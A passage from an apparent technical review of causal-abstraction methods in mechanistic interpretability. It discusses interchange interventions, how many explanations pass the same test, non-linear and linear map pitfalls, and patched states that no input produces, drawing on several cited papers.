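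This works only if every noise variable has an asymmetric distribution that differs from all the others and from their mirror images. Two normally distributed noise variables would be indistinguishable. Sturma and colleagues can then recover the joint distribution of measurements that nobody took together, but they need additional conditions to recover the causal graph of the shared variables. Without pairs, they have to assume far more about the noise and the mixing function than Brehmer and colleagues do.

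### A new outcome for every combination

Shuffling the sources among the bases doesn't invalidate an interchange intervention, because the investigator can run the network again on the new pairs. Suppose a second base prompt has the labels M, T, R and F. The list pairs the coconut prompt with a source whose correct option is fourth, and the second prompt with a source whose correct option is first.

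| Base labels | Expected answer, listed source | Expected answer, sources exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| X, C, P, A | A | X |
| M, T, R, F | M | F |

Every combination of base and source has a well-defined expected answer, and patching produces an actual answer to compare with it. Exchanging the sources between two pairs therefore replaces two experiments with two others that are just as informative. With paired views, no one can rephotograph the first scene with the second scene's changes.

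The source only needs to supply a value for the variable, and that value can also come from elsewhere. Muratore and Mathis also trained a subspace together with a small linear map that calculates an edit from the answer the investigator requests, without any source prompt. On new multiple-choice prompts, Gemma gave the requested option 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.2 per cent when the same kind of map was attached to a random subspace.

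The experiment shuffled which source went with which base, but it kept each base paired with its own patched run. Training always compared the patched output with the target for the same base and source. If the patched outputs had been shuffled among the bases, an answer of "A" to the coconut prompt might have been compared with the labels M, T, R and F, which would have been meaningless. The permutation result therefore gives no reason to think that the pairing between base and patched runs is unnecessary.

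Random pairing also works only if the pool contains the contrasts the test requires. If the four positions are equally common, a random source's correct position differs from the base's about three-quarters of the time. When the contrasts are rare, as with matching objects in the equality task, researchers have to build them into the prompts before pairing at random.

### New labels for the same options

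The training prompts labelled their options with capital letters. To test whether the subspace depended on these letters, Muratore and Mathis kept the trained subspaces fixed and relabelled the options in the source, the base or both. They tested their own method, a version of it trained on Gemma's top answer alone, and distributed alignment search. The expected answer was always the base's label for the source's position.

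When the source and base both used lowercase letters, all the subspaces scored 100 per cent. They scored 92.4 to 95.8 per cent when the source used digits and the base used capital letters. When the base used digits, the score fell to between 45.3 and 49.3 per cent, although Gemma answered 95 per cent of digit-labelled questions correctly without a patch.

These low scores still overstate how well the patches work. In a third of the evaluation pairs, the base and source have the same correct position and differ only in their labels, so a patch with no effect gives the expected answer. On digit-labelled bases, making no edit scored about 32 per cent. If the patches didn't change the answers in those pairs, they produced the right new answer in only about 20 to 26 per cent of the pairs that required a change.

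Copying the whole activation vector helps show what the subspaces leave out. When the source used capital letters and the base used digits, a full copy made Gemma output the source's letter in 44 per cent of pairs. In a separate test with lowercase sources and uppercase bases, none of the trained subspaces ever transferred the lowercase letter, so they evidently carry something more abstract than the answer's label.

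Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace encodes position independently of the source's labels, but that Gemma does not rely on the subspace alone when the base has digits. This fits the asymmetry between source and base. The result depended on the base's labels, so a test that used only capital letters would have missed the asymmetry, however many sources it included. Varying the bases therefore matters as well as varying the sources.

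### What the investigator still supplies

The permutation experiment covers one variable at one layer of one model. It is unclear whether pairing would matter as little for the city attributes, where the method scored below distributed alignment search. Even the random pairs came from prompts that the investigator had declared comparable. All the multiple-choice prompts had four options in a known order, so every source had a value that could be transferred to every base. Many of the city sources contained no question about an attribute, so Muratore and Mathis had to ask the model a separate question to obtain the source's value.

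Writing the list of answers also requires knowledge about the variable. To list the possible answers to 47 + 28 as 75 with the carry and 65 without it, the investigator must know how to add and what a carry does to the sum. For the multiple-choice task, the investigator has to decide that position is the variable and that the answer is the label at that position. These decisions cover much of what a high-level model would specify, though they leave open how the network finds the correct option.

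The main experiments still used correct answers to filter the training prompts, keeping only those the model answered correctly. In the test with 768 updates, removing this filter lowered the score on Gemma from 90.24 to 89.34, a drop that is again about the size of the spread between runs.

Muratore and Mathis warn that more than one subspace may pass the interchange test. More varied sources can rule out some of the wrong subspaces, but the experiment does not show that only one subspace remains.

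The base and source may differ in their question, labels and correct position. The base and patched runs share a prompt and, at the patched site, all activations outside the copied subspace. The investigator chooses the target variable, lists its possible answers, and observes the activations and the probability of each answer. Training finds a subspace that transfers the variable on most of the tested pairs, but it doesn't determine the axes within that subspace, and other subspaces may work equally well.

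## Different explanations that pass the same interchange tests

Nobody can count how many other subspaces of a large language model would pass the same interchange test as the reported one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be tested. Fewer than 2 per cent of these networks had exactly one explanation with a perfect score, and the typical number of such explanations rose steeply with network size.

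### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained each network on a logic gate such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of equal size, and an output.

An explanation here consists of an algorithm and a mapping. The algorithm is a formula built from "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The mapping assigns each intermediate variable in the formula to one or more neurons and specifies which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Two explanations are incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A mapping passes if every intermediate variable has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the accuracy covers all 16 combinations of base and source.

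Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that the type of network they tested is deep enough to compute. In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, four of these formulas passed the interchange tests, with 12 perfect mappings in total.

| Formula for inputs A and B | Perfect mappings |
|---|---|
| ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∧ (A ∨ B) | 4 |
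| ¬(((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | 4 |

The count overstates how much the explanations disagree. The first two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. The same is true of the last two. That leaves two algorithms and six mappings. The longer algorithm computes the complete answer in the second hidden layer, then redundantly combines it with A ∨ B again. The shorter one has no intermediate variable in that layer.

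On average, networks of this size had 2.7 algorithms that passed and 9.9 perfect mappings. Another XOR network had 159 perfect mappings for two algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

It is unclear how far these results extend to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but argue that anyone who believes this must show why. In an experiment that did not use interchange interventions, they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 groups of connections in its last few layers that could each do those layers' work alone.

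### What more pairs could settle

No further pairs exist for XOR, so any remaining ambiguity that needs resolving must be resolved another way. The choice of labels does not need resolving, because setting ¬(A ∧ B) to 0 is the same operation as setting A ∧ B to 1, so no experiment could favour either description. Latent variables recovered up to rescaling are ambiguous in a similarly harmless way.

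The location of a variable matters more. Call the neurons in the first hidden layer h₀, h₁ and h₂. Both mappings for the first formula place ¬(A ∧ B) in h₁, but one places A ∨ B in h₀ and the other in h₂. Méloux and colleagues use a definition in which each test copies one variable at a time. Copying both variables at once is a stricter test, as the following two experiments show.

| Location of A ∨ B | Experiment | h₀ comes from | h₁ comes from | h₂ comes from | Predicted output |
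|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | Base (0, 0), copy A ∨ B from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ | Base (1, 0), copy both variables from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The three activations are identical in both rows, so the network must give the same output. The first row is one of the 16 ordinary tests, all of which the mapping to h₀ passes, so that output is 1. The mapping to h₂ therefore fails in the second row. The mapping to h₀ fails by the same argument with h₀ and h₂ exchanged, so both mappings would be rejected. Geiger and colleagues did copy two variables from two sources in the equality task. Some of the ambiguity in the XOR network therefore comes from the choice of interventions, although stricter tests need not leave exactly one explanation.

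### Inputs that always vary together

Most tasks have far more than four inputs, so new pairs can help if they contain new combinations of values. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case with no new combinations to test. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and its output depends only on the first. An investigator proposes a high-level model with one input, but matches that input to the original model's second input. The proposal satisfies the definition of a causal abstraction, even though the second input doesn't affect the output.

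The definition in the post requires interventions only on intermediate variables, so nobody sets one input without the other. The error would appear if the model later received unequal inputs, such as (0, 1).

An investigator who can find separate activations for the two inputs could patch them one at a time to determine which input the output depends on. Suppose the output copies the first input, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). Patching only the first input's activation changes the output to 0, while patching only the second's leaves it at 1. However, the patched run contains a combination of values that never occurs in the model's normal use.

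One commenter on the post points out that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any finite set of inputs, someone can construct another model that behaves identically on all of them but differently on a new one. The post's author agrees, but says the main point is that the abstraction misdescribes what happens inside the model even on the inputs it covers. Another commenter suggests adding an explicit condition to such explanations, in this case "the two inputs are equal". The author answers that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good one.

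The condition seems sufficient for only predicting the output on equal inputs, but editing the model or using it elsewhere requires knowing which input it reads. Sparse shift autoencoders have the same limit with concepts that always change together, so their theorem includes the diversity condition.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Because some networks store information in ways that no rotation can isolate, a more flexible map seems an obvious improvement on distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm that solves a task then passes perfectly in any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

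- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

An unrestricted map can pass interchange tests because of how it handles patched states. Such a map can be any one-to-one function between activations and new coordinates. After a swap, some coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base, and usually no input produces that combination. The map can therefore translate the combination back into whatever activations lead to the predicted output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network's states and outputs. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that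 training would find it or that it would work on new inputs.

In practice, training often finds such a map. On the equality task, rotations again did worse in the third layer than in the first, but non-linear maps had almost perfect scores in every layer. The evidence that the network represents the two relations mainly in its first layer therefore depends on restricting the map. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps still scored above 80 per cent.

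Sutter, Minder and colleagues also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. A non-linear map reached perfect accuracy in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, the map's accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout training, whereas the accuracy of a rotation roughly followed the model's improvement on the task.

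The most useful check was to test the non-linear map on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences, and the map failed. A map that captured how the model represents word order should have worked with any names. Testing on new prompts with the same names would have missed this failure.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, an investigator has to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do this. Muratore and Mathis restrict their method to linear maps because success is less informative when the alignment is non-linear.

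### False carries with a linear map

Linear maps can mislead too. Unlike rotations, general linear maps let an edit read along one direction and write along another, as the earlier example with two attributes required. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this freedom also lets a search connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal computation.

A made-up layer with two activations, c and t, shows how this works. c is 1 if adding the units digits of two numbers produces a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses c. t is normally 0, and the network adds 10t to its answer. For 27 + 64, the state (c, t) is (1, 0) and the answer is 91. The source is 18 + 11, which has no carry.

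Now suppose the edit takes the difference in c, which is −2, and adds all of it to c and half of it to t. The new state is (−1, −1) and the answer becomes 81. An algorithm with a carry variable predicts this same answer, even though the network never used c. If the edit added three times as much to t, the answer would fall by 30 instead.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B, which solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions. The *MIB* benchmark had failed to locate a carry variable in this model with a rotation. A rotation followed by a general linear map on two coordinates could produce the predicted answers. In this two-dimensional space, problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer.

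Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. This is limited evidence that the model does not use the two dimensions, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The researchers could also make the supposed carry change answers by amounts other than 10, which is stronger evidence because no real carry does this.

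They even made a smaller model behave as if a subject's gender determined the number of the verb, so that "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are". Their theorem shows that an invertible linear map can connect two directions, whether or not the network does, if one direction separates the two kinds of input clearly enough relative to the variation within each kind and the other can steer the output. A version with stricter conditions covers rotations.

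### Patched states that no input produces

Even a plain swap of one coordinate can take a network outside its normal range. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of a source at (1, 0) into a base at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, unless the natural region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swap produces a state outside it. They also tested three common intervention methods, including a form of distributed alignment search. With all three, the altered states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

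An unusual patched state can be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of an activation, its exact value makes no difference. Later layers may also be unaffected by the direction in which the patched state is unusual. But the state can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input, and the output may then be correct because of a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

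*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example. A network turns a number x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The activation h₁ has no effect on the output. The activation h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when the base is 3 and the source is 7.

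| Swap along | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₂ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₃ | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

The last swap works as well as the one along h₃, though it leaves h₃ unchanged. It activates h₂ using the difference in h₁ between the two inputs. Testing more pairs would not distinguish the two swaps, because the swap along this diagonal gives the source's number for every base and source. Checking whether the patched state occurs in normal runs would help, since h₂ is never 2 in those runs.

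Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences about two people in which the model should name the one who received something. They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they patched | Reduction, internal layer | Reduction, main stream |
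|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by alignment search | 47% | 141% |
| Same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

The internal layer is the hidden part of the model's eighth feed-forward block, and the main stream is the vector that passes from block to block. Patching the entire internal layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction within it weakened that answer substantially. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence anything downstream eliminated most of this effect. In the main stream, the direction kept almost all of its effect after the same removal, which supports the view that the model uses it.

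In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, though they say the examples have advanced the field.

The three-neuron network partly supports this objection. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden coordinates makes the supposedly false direction the faithful one, so the labels "false" and "faithful" depend on the choice of axes. They argue that such a rotation would be artificial in a real model, because it would have to mix separate components. The comparison in GPT-2 small is better evidence, because the weights determine which part of a direction has no effect. It also shows that an illusion is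 a matter of degree, since 14 of the 47 points remained.

False carries are harder to detect by looking for unusual states, because the steering direction may be active in normal runs on other inputs. The patched state can therefore resemble one that the model produces without patching.

Brehmer and colleagues' theorem also does not apply directly to patched states that no input produces, because it requires a single mixing function g for both observations in a pair. In the three-neuron network, g maps a number x to (x, 0, x). The state (5, 2, 3) does not have this form, so no value of the latent variable could produce it. Adding h₂ as another latent variable would extend g to cover this state, but the learner would then recover a variable that never varies in normal use, and the result would describe the network under patching rather than its ordinary computation.

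Grant and colleagues propose keeping patched states close to natural ones. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, and penalise departures from that average during the search. In a language model, this reduced divergence from natural states without lowering interchange accuracy, as long as the penalty was small. In a small artificial task, a search trained only on this penalty transferred better to new classes. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, which Grant and colleagues cannot reliably tell apart.

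### Whether success on the task is enough

Some researchers think it is unnecessary to search for a unique explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, set out by Nanda and others in 2025, that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would advance their ultimate goal and judge a method by its results on those tasks. If an edit reliably makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter whether the model normally uses the edited direction. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this view could settle the dispute over illusions, since a subspace can be useful for predicting and controlling outputs even if it misrepresents the mechanism.

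Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on a test task is weak evidence of reaching the goal unless the test rules out explanations that pass it but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They think an identifiability theorem would show in advance which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

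The failure on new names illustrates both the problem and a pragmatic solution. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the fault by testing on different data, without an identifiability theorem. Such a test covers only changes that someone has thought of, whereas a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. Neither offers much protection against a change in deployment that the investigator did not foresee and the assumptions exclude.

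How precise an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right block of coordinates, while editing a single fact requires separate variables. An explanation of the XOR network that confuses h₀ with h₂ would be enough to predict the network's normal output, but not to decide which neuron to remove.

### How often papers state their assumptions

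*Position*, published by Lin and Liu in May 2026, examines how interpretability papers handle these questions. Lin and Liu distinguish validation, such as high interchange accuracy, from the assumptions that would make it evidence for a particular mechanism. None of the ten papers they chose from several branches of the field had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three more did so partially. The two that kept validation and assumptions separate were both critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

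Two people independently coded each paper in a further sample of 30. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, and counted between 19 and 26 that substituted validation for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. Both findings are limited because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether the main text contains a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions.

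The smaller sample is better evidence because Lin and Liu searched the main texts. But they selected the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the sample cannot show how common the practice is. They recommend that researchers who make causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For an interchange experiment, the list would include the permitted maps, the range of inputs, and the effect of patched states that no input produces.

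In the experiments on small networks, the base and patched runs share an input and can differ only in the copied neurons and what depends on them. The investigator chooses the target variable and observes every activation and output for every possible pair. The pairs determine which explanations get perfect scores, and these explanations can differ in their algorithm, in the neurons that carry its variables, and in the labels of the variables' values.
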